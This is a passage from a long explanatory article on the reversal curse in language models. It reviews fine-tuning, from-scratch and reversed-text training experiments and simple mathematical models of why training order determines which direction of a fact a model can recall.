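# The reversal curse as a test of directional co-occurrence accounts of factual recall

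## The reversal curse and the explanations offered for it

The reversal curse is a failure of language models to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. After training on text that puts one item, A, before another, B, a model can usually produce B when a question mentions A, but often cannot produce A when a question mentions B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and gave its best-known example. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

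People also have some trouble recalling things in reverse, and most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human ordering effect as stark as the one they found in models.

A forward question gives the item that came first in the training text and asks for the second; a reverse question does the opposite. The question about Pfeiffer's son is therefore a reverse question only if GPT-4's training text mostly named Cruise before Pfeiffer. That is plausible, but the researchers did not know what the text contained, so they called their conclusions from real celebrities tentative.

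Definitions of the curse also differ in strength. Berglund and colleagues use a strict version, under which a model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (both invented) and is then given only the description assigns the correct name no higher probability than a random one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) uses a looser test, in which the model handles a statement linking a to b well but has difficulty with the inverse statement linking b to a. The difference matters because a model that is merely worse in reverse has still learned something about the reverse direction.

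### What a single sentence teaches

The models in question are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They assign a text of L tokens the probability

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}),

and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise each of these factors on real text. Pretraining does this over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set, which researchers can write themselves and so control down to the order of the words.

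Suppose the corpus contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer." The model is trained to predict "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", then "Lee" after that, and so on. It is also trained to predict "Tom", but only from the text before the sentence. It never has to predict "Tom Cruise" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" already in the context. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces the probability of B given A, while the reverse question asks for the probability of A given B, which is a different quantity.

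Bayes' rule relates the two directions: P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B). Anyone with a complete table of people and their mothers could therefore work back from a mother to her child. Ordinary left-to-right prediction doesn't include this step, and computing P(B) would require summing over everyone whose mother might be Pfeiffer. The rule also relates probabilities only within sentences of one form, such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer." The training objective doesn't force a model's predictions for that sentence to agree with its predictions for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise."

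Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation in which an update on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B. But they call the update "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicts B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B.

In the fine-tuning experiments of Berglund and colleagues with invented celebrities, accuracy in the untrained order stayed close to zero. One might have hoped for better, because writers often state the same fact in both orders, sometimes within one document. A corpus that contains "A is B" is therefore more likely to contain "B is A" as well. A model that had learned this regularity would raise the probability of the reversed sentence even if that sentence never appeared in its training data.

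### An explanation from the training text

According to the directional co-occurrence account, a sentence teaches a model a fact only in the order the sentence states it, so recall should depend on how often each order appears in the training text. For a question that gives B and asks for A, the exposure count n(B→A) is the number of training passages in which A follows B, so that the model trains on predicting A from B. On this account, success with that question rises with n(B→A) and depends little on n(A→B). In the strictest form of the account, it does not depend on n(A→B) at all, so a thousand sentences that mention Cruise before Pfeiffer would not help a model name Pfeiffer's son.

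Berglund and colleagues guessed that their celebrity results arise because text in which the parent precedes the famous child is probably rarer than text in the opposite order. This is plausible, since articles about Tom Cruise mention his mother but few articles start from her. A bigger corpus may not help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, which says that a few words account for much of any text while most words are rare. A rare fact may appear in only a handful of passages, all of which may state it in the same direction.

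Diffusion language models fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so they do not have the left-to-right restriction. *DiffER* (2026) argues that they may still inherit an imbalance from large-scale pretraining data, with P(B | A) far above P(A | B) for many facts. If so, the order of the training text matters in addition to the direction in which a model reads it.

The Cruise example has become hard to use. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, an undated lesson for programming students, has them ask a current model the Pfeiffer question, with the expectation that a newer model will answer correctly. It then hints that the date of the original study explains why. Discussion of the curse since then has probably put Pfeiffer's name before Cruise's across the web. This anecdote fits the co-occurrence account, but the lesson offers no measurements.

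How often a name appears in the text might matter as well as the order. Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, is a rare name in any position. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) traces differences between equivalent statements to entity frequency, which is how often each name occurs in the corpus. Real celebrities confound frequency with order, because a famous child and an obscure parent differ in both.

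### Two explanations from the network

The co-occurrence account concerns the text. What the text has done to the network is a separate matter, and here there are two proposals.

On the storage asymmetry view, training on a fact in one order stores a link from A to B in the weights but no link from B to A. If so, no test should find any trace of the reverse link. The model should answer no reverse questions correctly, show no preference for the correct name over a random one, and do no better when the question is reworded or when it has longer to work on it.

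Retrieval asymmetry is the view that the weights store the fact in a form that could support recall in both directions, but B is a poor cue for retrieving it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes missing knowledge (empty shelves) from knowledge the model holds but cannot reach (lost keys). Its example is the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. If the model holds the fact but cannot reach it, a better cue should help it produce the band's name.

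Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing an answer unaided, from recognition, which is picking out or confirming an answer when it is shown. A person with a name on the tip of the tongue cannot recall it but will often recognise it. Calderon and colleagues apply this distinction to models. They argue that a model that lacks the association in both directions should do poorly on reverse questions in every format, including multiple choice, while one that recognises an answer it cannot produce must hold the association in some form.

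A good multiple-choice score does not by itself refute storage asymmetry, because the model may have worked forward from the options. If "Tom Cruise" is one of them, the model can recall that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and see that she matches the question. This forward lookup needs only the link from A to B, which the storage view grants, so it must be ruled out before the score can count against that view. Failure to answer is also ambiguous. Berglund and colleagues note that training rewards predicting what people would write, so a model might have inferred "B is A" and still not produce it when prompted.

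It is also unclear how sharp the line between the two views is. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, describe recall as a lookup in which some internal representation serves as the key, and its make-up determines which questions can reach the fact. They say that in an autoregressive model the key forms on the subject of the sentence and no matching key forms on the object. This could be described either as a missing reverse link or as a stored fact that can be reached only from the subject. It is more useful to distinguish the views by whether they predict that some cue can elicit A without giving it away.

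A model that answers in both directions might hold one representation of the fact that serves both questions, or two entries that training stored separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models whose training had largely removed the reversal curse, and their evidence favours two entries. This fits the storage view, which holds that a model can give the reverse answer only if training stored it.

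Both views are compatible with the co-occurrence account, which concerns a cause in the training data, while they concern its effect in the network. If the corpus almost never puts Pfeiffer before Cruise, storage asymmetry means that the model never formed the reverse link because it rarely had to predict Cruise from Pfeiffer. Retrieval asymmetry means that the model stored the fact from the Cruise-first sentences, but Pfeiffer's name remained a bad cue because the model was rarely trained to use it as one. More Pfeiffer-first sentences would help in both cases, which suggests that a rise in accuracy with n(B→A) will not be enough to choose between them.

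### Which relations run both ways

How a fact is reversed depends on its relation. The inverse of "parent of" is "child of", so reversing a "parent of" fact means changing the relation word as well as swapping the names. Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, class "parent of" as antisymmetric, meaning that if it holds from A to B, it does not hold from B to A. A model that only swapped the names would therefore produce a false statement.

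Symmetric relations such as "sibling" or "borders" are useful for experiments because reversing them changes only the order of the names. A difference in performance therefore cannot come from the model being less familiar with "child" than with "parent". He and colleagues give the example of the footballer Diego Maradona. OLMo2-13B, a model with openly published training data, confirmed that he has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but did not confirm that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. These were yes-or-no judgements with both names in the prompt, so recognition also depended on direction. This does not fit easily with a simple account in which recall fails and recognition survives.

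*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used inverse pairs to vary the relation word and the order of the names separately. For a model trained on "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" uses a new relation word but still goes from A to B. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the word but reverses the order. The paper found that failure depended on the order of the names. If models failed because they had not learned that fathers have sons, the question about the son should have been the hard one.

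One-to-many relations can produce an apparent reversal failure that has nothing to do with the curse. A person has one biological mother, but a mother may have several children, and "Name a child of B" then has several right answers. For a mother of four, even a faultless model that spread its probability evenly would give each child only a quarter. P(B | A) would then be far above P(A | B), and a researcher who scored the model on the probability of one particular child could mistake the difference for the curse. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this by asking GPT-4 each question ten times and counting a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. One-to-many relations may also be harder to learn. According to *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), the more plausible continuations a text has at a given point, the harder it is for a model to learn their distribution.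 The cleanest tests therefore use facts with exactly one right answer in each direction, such as those about the invented celebrities, each of whom had a description meant to fit nobody else.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Models can reliably reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three worked examples followed by a statement about an invented celebrity, then asked for the statement in reverse. Every model size scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 100% in one direction and about 97% in the other. When models from the same family were instead fine-tuned on such statements, they scored near zero on reversals.

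Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematically with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the entire celebrity dataset in the prompt, the model scored close to the maximum on reversals. After fine-tuning on the same data in the forward order, it scored close to zero, although choosing at random between the correct name and the three wrong ones offered would have got about a quarter right. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects competition from other names and does not by itself show that the model had learned nothing about the correct one.

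The advantage of the prompt was smaller for nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). When the facts belonged to a larger set of related categories and properties, fine-tuning alone produced some reversal above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that neighbouring facts helped, because a model trained on both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has another way to connect eagles back to birds. A correct reverse answer can therefore come from something other than a reversed sentence in the training text.

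When the prompt contains "Plato taught Aristotle", a model asked who taught Aristotle can find Aristotle's name and copy the one beside it. *Latent learning* (2025) uses this example and treats the version without the sentence as the crucial test, since the model must then get from Aristotle to Plato through its weights alone. Success with the prompt rules out one explanation of the curse, that models cannot perform the inversion. Failures of storage or retrieval remain possible explanations, because the prompt supplies both the link and the means of reaching it.

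A model that cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have learned no link from her name to his, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from her name. It is unclear which is true, and whether we could find out by counting how often her name comes before his in the training corpus.

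## Experiments that control the order of the training text

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name came before Tom Cruise's in GPT-4's training text. Researchers who write the training text themselves know how many times it presents each fact in the order a question tests, and they can set that number to zero for reverse questions.

### Fine-tuning on invented facts

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a description, and assigned them at random to three groups of 30. The training sentences always gave the name first for one group, always gave the description first for the second, and used both orders, in separate documents, for the third. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 documents of one sentence each. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on these documents and then tested each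 fact from the first two groups with ten new wordings.

The most informative comparison uses questions that give a description and ask for the name. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered 96.7% of these correctly for description-first celebrities and 0.0% for name-first celebrities. Celebrities were assigned to the two groups at random and each name appeared in 30 documents, so the groups differed only in whether the name or the description came first, and entity frequency can't explain the gap.

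Questions that gave the name and asked for the description showed the same pattern, with 50.0% correct for name-first celebrities and 0.1% for description-first ones. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because scoring required an exact match, which is easier to produce for a name than for a description.

More text in the trained order did not help models answer reverse questions. The researchers tried 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases each, a total of 40,000 documents. Their smallest model correctly answered 99.9% of the trained-order questions about description-first celebrities, but none of the reverse questions about either group. This result fits the strict form of the co-occurrence account.

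Changing the fine-tuning method made no difference either. Prompt tuning leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors placed before the prompt. Berglund and colleagues used it to teach Llama-7B a single fact about a celebrity, with the name stated first. The model then predicted the celebrity's name no better from the correct description than from unrelated text.

The training text gave facts about some celebrities in both orders, which might have taught the model to reverse the other facts. It didn't, though 30 facts may be too few to teach this.

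In another, larger experiment, Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". One training set contained instructions that put the question first (answer this question with this answer), and the other contained instructions that put the answer first (give this answer when you see this question). Each training set also showed the question followed by its answer for 1,000 of the pairs, but gave only the instruction for the other 100.

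Llama-1 models of three sizes answered more than 80% of the 100 held-out questions correctly when the training instructions put the question first, but fewer than 7% when the instructions put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the correct answers in the answer-first condition to chance, since a model that repeats a trained answer to a related question will sometimes be right. The answer-first models had trained on 1,000 cases that paired an answer-first instruction with a question-first example, but they did not extend the pattern to the 100 held-out questions.

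### Training from scratch on biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they controlled all the training text. Each biography has six sentences, which give a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The person's name always comes first.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the models on reverse questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The hardest questions gave only a birth date and asked for the full name, while the easiest gave all six facts and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero even on the easiest questions, whether the models saw the reverse questions during pretraining or in fine-tuning afterwards. The failure persisted in models about five times larger and with five million people instead of 100,000.

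The models had learned the biographies well. After training on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, they correctly answered over 96% of forward questions about people whose questions they had never seen.

The exposure count needs a careful definition, as one version of the biographies shows. In this version, every sentence starts with the person's full name, and the sentences come in random order. A biography might state that Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton, and then that Anya Briar Forger studied communications, which puts "Princeton" before the second mention of her name. With five shuffled biographies, her name would follow her birthplace at least once in about four of them. A simple count of which item precedes which would therefore predict some success with reverse questions, but accuracy stayed near zero.

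Allen-Zhu and Li found that reverse recall improved only when some of the facts came before the first appearance of the name. Repeating the name after the facts probably doesn't help because the model can copy "Anya Briar Forger" from the top of the biography without learning anything about Princeton.

Lampinen and colleagues may have seen the same effect in their fine-tuning experiments. When a document stated one fact in several ways, their models learned more if the researchers made each sentence a separate training example. They suggest that a model learns less from a statement when the preceding text already makes it likely.

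A passage should therefore count towards n(B→A) only if the model has to predict A from B when A has not appeared shortly before. This condition is hard to meet in natural text, because writers who state a fact in both orders often do so in one document. If the reversed sentence comes second, the model may learn very little from it.

### Adding text in the missing order

Researchers have also added the missing order to the training text to see whether recall returns. Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to the second sentence, the third sentence or the end of the biography. Golovneva and colleagues kept the original text and added a reversed copy of every passage.

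The simplest method reverses the order of the words, which turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". A second method keeps names intact and reverses everything around them. A third cuts the text into short random segments and reverses the order of the segments. In each case the model still reads from left to right, but a sentence that began with Cruise's name and ended with his mother's now begins with hers, so the model has to predict "Cruise" with her name already in the context.

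The table gives the accuracy of Golovneva and colleagues' models on reverse questions, using whichever method of reversal worked best for each task.

| Reverse question | Ordinary training | With reversed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Partner of a five-word code name, in random pairs | 0% | 100% |
| Full name of an invented person, from all six biographical facts | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Name of an invented celebrity, from the description (7-billion-parameter model) | 0.0% | 99.0% |
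| Description of an invented celebrity, from the name (7-billion-parameter model) | 4.0% | 70.0% |
| Real celebrity, from a parent's name (1.4-billion-parameter model, one attempt) | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Lampinen and colleagues also restored reverse recall, but they had a language model write the extra training text. They showed it examples of rephrasing and reversal, had it list what followed from each training sentence, and added its output to the fine-tuning set. On the celebrity dataset of Berglund and colleagues, this raised accuracy on reversals from near zero to almost the level the model reached with the entire dataset in its prompt.

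Every fact in the added sentences was already in the training set. Lampinen and colleagues describe the reversed facts as hidden in the original data and made more accessible by the extra text. Although this wording resembles the retrieval view, it describes the data. An advocate of the storage view would say that the extra sentences wrote the missing links into the weights.

The successful interventions all reversed the facts on which the researchers tested the models. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that once the training text puts the facts before the name, asking for the name is no longer a reverse question. The results are therefore strong evidence that the order of the text causes success or failure, but they don't show what training on the original text had stored in the weights.

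The recovered recall also depended closely on how the added text was reversed. A model trained on reversed copies that kept names intact could produce a person's full name from all six facts 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. With copies reversed word by word, which puts the last name before the first, the rates were 99.3% for last names and 0.0% for full names.

No method enabled a model to produce a person's name from a birth date alone. The biographies use 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, so some people share a birth date, but a model that remembered every biography would still give the right name about half the time. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to associate it with all the preceding facts together. When the question included three facts, the model trained on reversed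 text that kept names intact gave the right full name 87.8% of the time.

A count of pairs would again be misleading here. It would treat each reversed biography as an exposure, because the birth date comes before the first mention of the name, but the model never had to predict the name from the date alone. How much a model learns about one cue from a passage depends on which other cues the passage contains.

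### What examples about other facts can teach

In three studies, training on examples of reversed facts didn't teach models to reverse other facts, which is evidence against the idea that they merely lack the habit. Berglund and colleagues tried 30 celebrities described in both orders and 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, and Allen-Zhu and Li tried reverse questions about 50,000 people. In Golovneva and colleagues' code-name task, a model trained in the ordinary way saw half of the pairs in both orders, but its accuracy on the reverse of the other half was zero.

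Zhu and colleagues found that small models can learn to invert a fact given in the prompt if they train on enough relationships stated both ways. They trained the models from scratch on text about groups of invented people, which stated each family relationship in both directions, for instance that A is the father of B and that B is the son of A. They then gave the model a new fact in the prompt, about people whose names had never appeared in training, and had it complete the inverse sentence. Accuracy was near zero until the training text covered about 2,000 groups, then climbed steeply to 95% at 10,000 groups.

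When the models had to answer a question about the new fact instead of completing a sentence, they needed more than 20,000 groups and reached about 85% accuracy. With 10,000 groups, accuracy on inverse relations rose from 13.5% when each group had one paragraph to 95.0% when each had ten differently worded ones. GPT-2, which had already been through ordinary pretraining, needed more examples than the models trained from scratch. Its accuracy stayed below 40% after 30,000 groups, then jumped to about 99% at 50,000.

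Two-way text can therefore teach a model that fathers have sons, and the model can apply this to people it has never encountered, although the new fact was in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues warn that, with so few names to choose from, a model might answer by matching names without any abstract understanding of the relation.

The skill didn't carry over to facts that the models had to recall from their weights. When the training text stated a relationship in only one direction, accuracy still depended on the order of the names. For facts about jobs, which the text stated in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical. The contrast between relationships and jobs is large. However, these results come mostly from single training runs on template sentences, so the exact thresholds may not transfer to natural text.

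This is some evidence against the retrieval view. If the fact is in the weights and B is just an unpractised cue, we might expect practice with 50,000 other people to help. Each cue may need its own practice, but then learning to use the cue looks much like storing a new link from B to A, which makes the two views harder to distinguish.

### Equal training in both directions

The failures might also occur because reverse questions are harder to learn, even when the training text covers them equally well. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, tested this with 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings, which have no meaning, grammar or differences in frequency. He trained each direction directly, so the experiment measures how hard each direction is to learn, not whether learning one direction transfers to the other.

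The key variable was how many A strings shared a B string. If five share one, a model given B can do no better than divide its probability evenly among the five. Its loss, the penalty that training reduces, then can't fall below ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. (A difference of one nat in log-probability means that one outcome is about 2.7 times as probable as another.) Sahasrabudhe subtracted this minimum from the loss and compared the excess.

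With one A for each B, a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch had the same excess loss in both directions. With five As for each B, its excess loss was 0.91 nats when predicting B from A and 2.07 when predicting A from B, a gap of 1.16. A simple network that processes the whole string at once instead of left to right had a gap of 0.22 nats on the same data. Starting the GPT-2 model from pretrained weights reduced its gap to 0.06 nats.

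The result for one-to-one pairs applies to the invented celebrities because each had a unique description. It suggests that neither direction is inherently harder when the training is equal. The result would be more convincing if the model had learned these pairs well, but its loss was 3.60 nats in both directions, against about 0.5 for the simpler network, so it may have been equally poor at both. Berglund and colleagues' description-first celebrities are better evidence, because accuracy on the same type of question was 96.7% when the training text used the order the question required.

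For one-to-many facts, equal exposure to both orders need not give equal accuracy in both directions. Even if a corpus mentions a mother before each of her children as often as after, the children might be harder for a model to learn than the mother. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the mother's name doesn't determine which child is meant. The rest depends on the network and its earlier training.

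### Whether fine-tuning misrepresents pretraining

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their invented facts and small fine-tuning sets are a limitation. They trained their models for ten passes over the same few thousand short sentences, which could encourage shortcuts that pretraining would not, such as the preference for trained answers that Lampinen and colleagues found. One could therefore argue that the curse is a side effect of fine-tuning.

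Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments are the most direct reply. Their models learned the facts in pretraining and failed just as completely to recall them in reverse, even when trained on biographies of millions of people, each worded in many ways.

Evidence from much larger models points the same way. A novel's sentences almost always appear in the same order, so researchers can be fairly confident about the direction of the training text without seeing it. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, and it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They present this only as an illustration because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, but it is hard to think of a source that would contain the novel's sentences in reverse order.

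Berglund and colleagues also cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters using influence functions, which estimate how much a given training example changes a model's output. When a model predicted B after A, passages with A before B had far more influence than passages with B before A. Passages with B first seemed to help only by making B more likely in general. The estimates rest on a series of approximations, and outsiders can't easily check them because the models are private.

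Golovneva and colleagues' argument from Zipf's law implies that a model learns the same thing from a sentence in pretraining as in fine-tuning. But a huge pretraining corpus contains common facts in both orders, which hides the reversal curse for those facts.

Their own pretraining experiment supports this only weakly. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on one trillion tokens in both the normal and the reversed direction. Training on reversed copies raised accuracy at naming a celebrity, given the parent, from 3.9% to 10.4% with ten attempts per question. But the ordinary model also scored 3.9% at naming the parent, given the celebrity. It recalled so little about these families in either direction that it barely showed a reversal curse, so the experiment isn't much of a test of whether reversed text can remove one.

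Allen-Zhu and Li drew most of their biographical facts independently at random, so only Anya Briar Forger's own biography connects her with Princeton or communications. Real facts are connected to other facts, which may be why Lampinen and colleagues saw some reversal among related facts. The controlled experiments therefore probably exaggerate how complete the failure is in natural text, but they still establish that the order of the text can cause it.

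### What the likelihood test rules out

A weak reverse link may not show up in accuracy, because another answer may still be more likely than the correct one. Berglund and colleagues therefore also measured log-probabilities. For each of the 30 name-first celebrities, they averaged the log-probability of the correct name over ten prompts containing the description and compared it with that of a randomly chosen wrong name.

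They did this for three training runs at each of four model sizes. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was slightly less likely, on average, than the random one.

This is evidence against a weak but usable reverse link. If training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" had created even a weak link from the description to her name, the description should have made her name more probable relative to other names. Competition from the names of description-first celebrities could still have kept her name from being the model's answer, but it should have reduced the probabilities of her name and another losing name in about the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. The likelihood test therefore partly avoids the problem that Lampinen and colleagues found with accuracy.

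Comparing the correct name with a random one avoids bias completely only if the model had never learned to give the random name as an answer. Berglund and colleagues drew the random names from the fine-tuning set. If some belonged to celebrities whose descriptions came first in the training text, or who appeared in both orders, the comparison would have been biased against the correct name. This might explain why the correct name so often scored lower than the random one. Such a bias could also hide a very weak link between the description and the correct name.

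The individual runs were also not very sensitive. The lowest p-value, 0.07, came from a run in which the random names were ahead by 0.94 nats. This implies that a difference would have to be a little over one nat to be reliably significant in a single run, which would make one name nearly three times as probable as the other. A single run could easily have missed a reverse link that raised the probability of the correct name by half. One would still expect such a link to favour the correct name in most of the 12 runs, but they tended to favour the random names. However, the runs aren't independent, because they all used the same 30 celebrities.

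The test provides much less evidence about whether a fact is stored but can't be reached from the description. All ten prompts gave the model the description, and the test measured the probability of the name that followed. The correct name gets no advantage if the weights don't contain the fact, or if they contain it in a form that the description doesn't activate. Changing the wording around the description doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the description itself stays the same.

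The biography experiments show that a model can store information and still fail to give it in answer to a reasonable question. Golovneva and colleagues' model gave people's full names from their biographies 99.0% of the time, so its weights contained the last names. When asked for only the last name, it was right 0.3% of the time, a result that on its own might have suggested it had never learned the last names. The model apparently had to write the first and middle names before it could give the last. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar with forward questions. Their models could give a person's full birth date correctly but often failed when asked for just the year, which comes after the month and day in the training text.

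Both examples measure accuracy, and nobody reports whether the likelihood of the missing name or year was also flat. In both, the model could reach the information by continuing in the trained order, which is consistent with the storage view. The same is true of a method that Allen-Zhu and Li observed in GPT-4. When asked for the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 could write down the given verse's number, subtract one, and recite the verse with that number. This works because Bibles and commentaries put the numbers both before and after the verses, so every step follows an order that the training text contains.

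Evidence for retrieval asymmetry would require a better cue than the description. Multiple-choice questions can supply one, but only if researchers can rule out forward lookup, in which the model starts from each name listed as an option and recalls its description.

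## Mathematical accounts of why one order teaches one direction

A very small model is enough to show how the order of the text could cause the failure. Suppose a model knows only four names, Cruise, Pfeiffer, Oasis and Boardwalk, and treats each as a single token. Its only weights are a table W, in which W[x, y] is the score of answer y when the cue is x. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores in the cue's row and divides each by their sum:

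p(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σᵥ exp(W[x, v]).

When the training text contains "Cruise" followed by "Pfeiffer", the model has to predict the second name from the first, and its loss is −log p(Pfeiffer | Cruise). This loss depends only on the four scores in Cruise's row, so its derivative with respect to any score in the other three rows is zero. Its derivative with respect to W[Cruise, v] is p(v | Cruise) − 1 when v is Pfeiffer and p(v | Cruise) otherwise.

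### One update, with numbers

If every score starts at zero, each answer has a probability of 0.25. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 subtracts the derivative from each score, so W[Cruise, Pfeiffer] rises by 0.75 and the other three scores in its row fall by 0.25 each. The table then looks like this.

| Cue | Cruise | Pfeiffer | Oasis | Boardwalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
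| Pfeiffer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oasis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boardwalk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict co-occurrence account is true of this model. The first copy of the sentence raises the probability of Pfeiffer given Cruise from 0.25 to 0.475, a second raises it to 0.646, and many copies bring it close to 1. The probability of Cruise given Pfeiffer stays at 0.25 because no copy changes Pfeiffer's row.

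Other sentences can make the reverse answer less likely than chance. If "Pfeiffer" then appears before "Boardwalk", the same rule lowers W[Pfeiffer, Cruise] to −0.25 and the probability of Cruise to 0.175.

The table treats the four names as separate, but real networks represent names as vectors that overlap. Suppose the score is xᵀΘy, where x and y are the vectors of the cue and the answer, and Θ is a square matrix of weights. A training step on "x then y" adds a multiple of x(y − ȳ)ᵀ to Θ, where ȳ is the average of all the name vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The reverse score, yᵀΘx, changes by the same multiple of (x·y)(x·y − x·ȳ). If the two vectors are perpendicular, x·y is zero and the reverse score doesn't change.

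Random unit vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and (x·y)² averages 1/d. With a thousand dimensions and a large vocabulary, the forward score therefore rises roughly a thousand times as much as the reverse score.

### Proofs for simple networks

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, began with this vector model. (This is not the Zhu group that trained models on family relationships.) Their training set contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order, so a model has examples from which it might learn that pairs can be reversed.

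They prove that the loss on the reverse of the single pair barely falls. If training cuts the training loss to a fraction r of its starting value, then with high probability the reverse loss is still at least r^ε times its starting value. ε can be arbitrarily small, provided the vectors have enough dimensions and the starting weights are small. With ε = 0.01, a thousandfold cut in the training loss would leave at least 93% of the reverse loss.

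The proof also covers a pretrained Θ, as long as it initially gives the new pairs roughly chance probability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even a model that had learned the concept of reversal would fail to apply it to new facts. The proof gives only limited support for this conclusion, because the model it analyzes has no words for relations and scores every pair with one matrix.

Their second proof concerns a one-layer transformer. Each training sentence has three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for inverse relations such as "parent of" and "child of". The proof assumes that the weights start at zero and that attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, excludes the token it starts from. The prediction then depends only on the first entity's row of a table, so the transformer behaves like W. During training, the probability of the right answer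 tends to 1 in the trained order but never exceeds 1/M in the untrained order, where M is the size of the vocabulary.

This result depends largely on the assumptions. Because attention skips the arrow, the model gives the same predictions after "B ←" as after "B →", so no number of two-way pairs could teach it that the arrows are inverses. In the pairs that appear in one order only, the second entity never begins a training sentence, so its row stays at zero, whereas in a real corpus almost any name is followed by other text.

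Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment that drops most of these restrictions. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Averaged over ten runs, the model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the reversals of the 60 one-order pairs. Given one name, the model's score for its partner was large in every trained direction and close to zero in the untrained ones. This agrees with the flat likelihoods that Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3 models.

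However, 140 pairs isn't many. The models trained on family relationships needed thousands of groups before they could invert even a fact in the prompt, so this experiment provides little evidence about what models might learn from many more two-way facts.

The same mathematics applies to chains of facts. A one-layer model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences forms no link from A to C, and has to output B before it can output C.

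### A remedy that reverses nothing

Whether the link is missing depends on what else is in the training text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, studied a one-layer transformer that gives equal attention to the entity and the relation, and represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Using opposites idealises the finding that relations correspond roughly to directions in word vectors. It also builds the inverse relation into the model, which then only has to learn who is married to whom.

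Their model's weight matrix is the product of two smaller components, as in transformers. Gradient descent on such a product favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the training data by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm tends to be small when a few shared patterns can generate the whole matrix.

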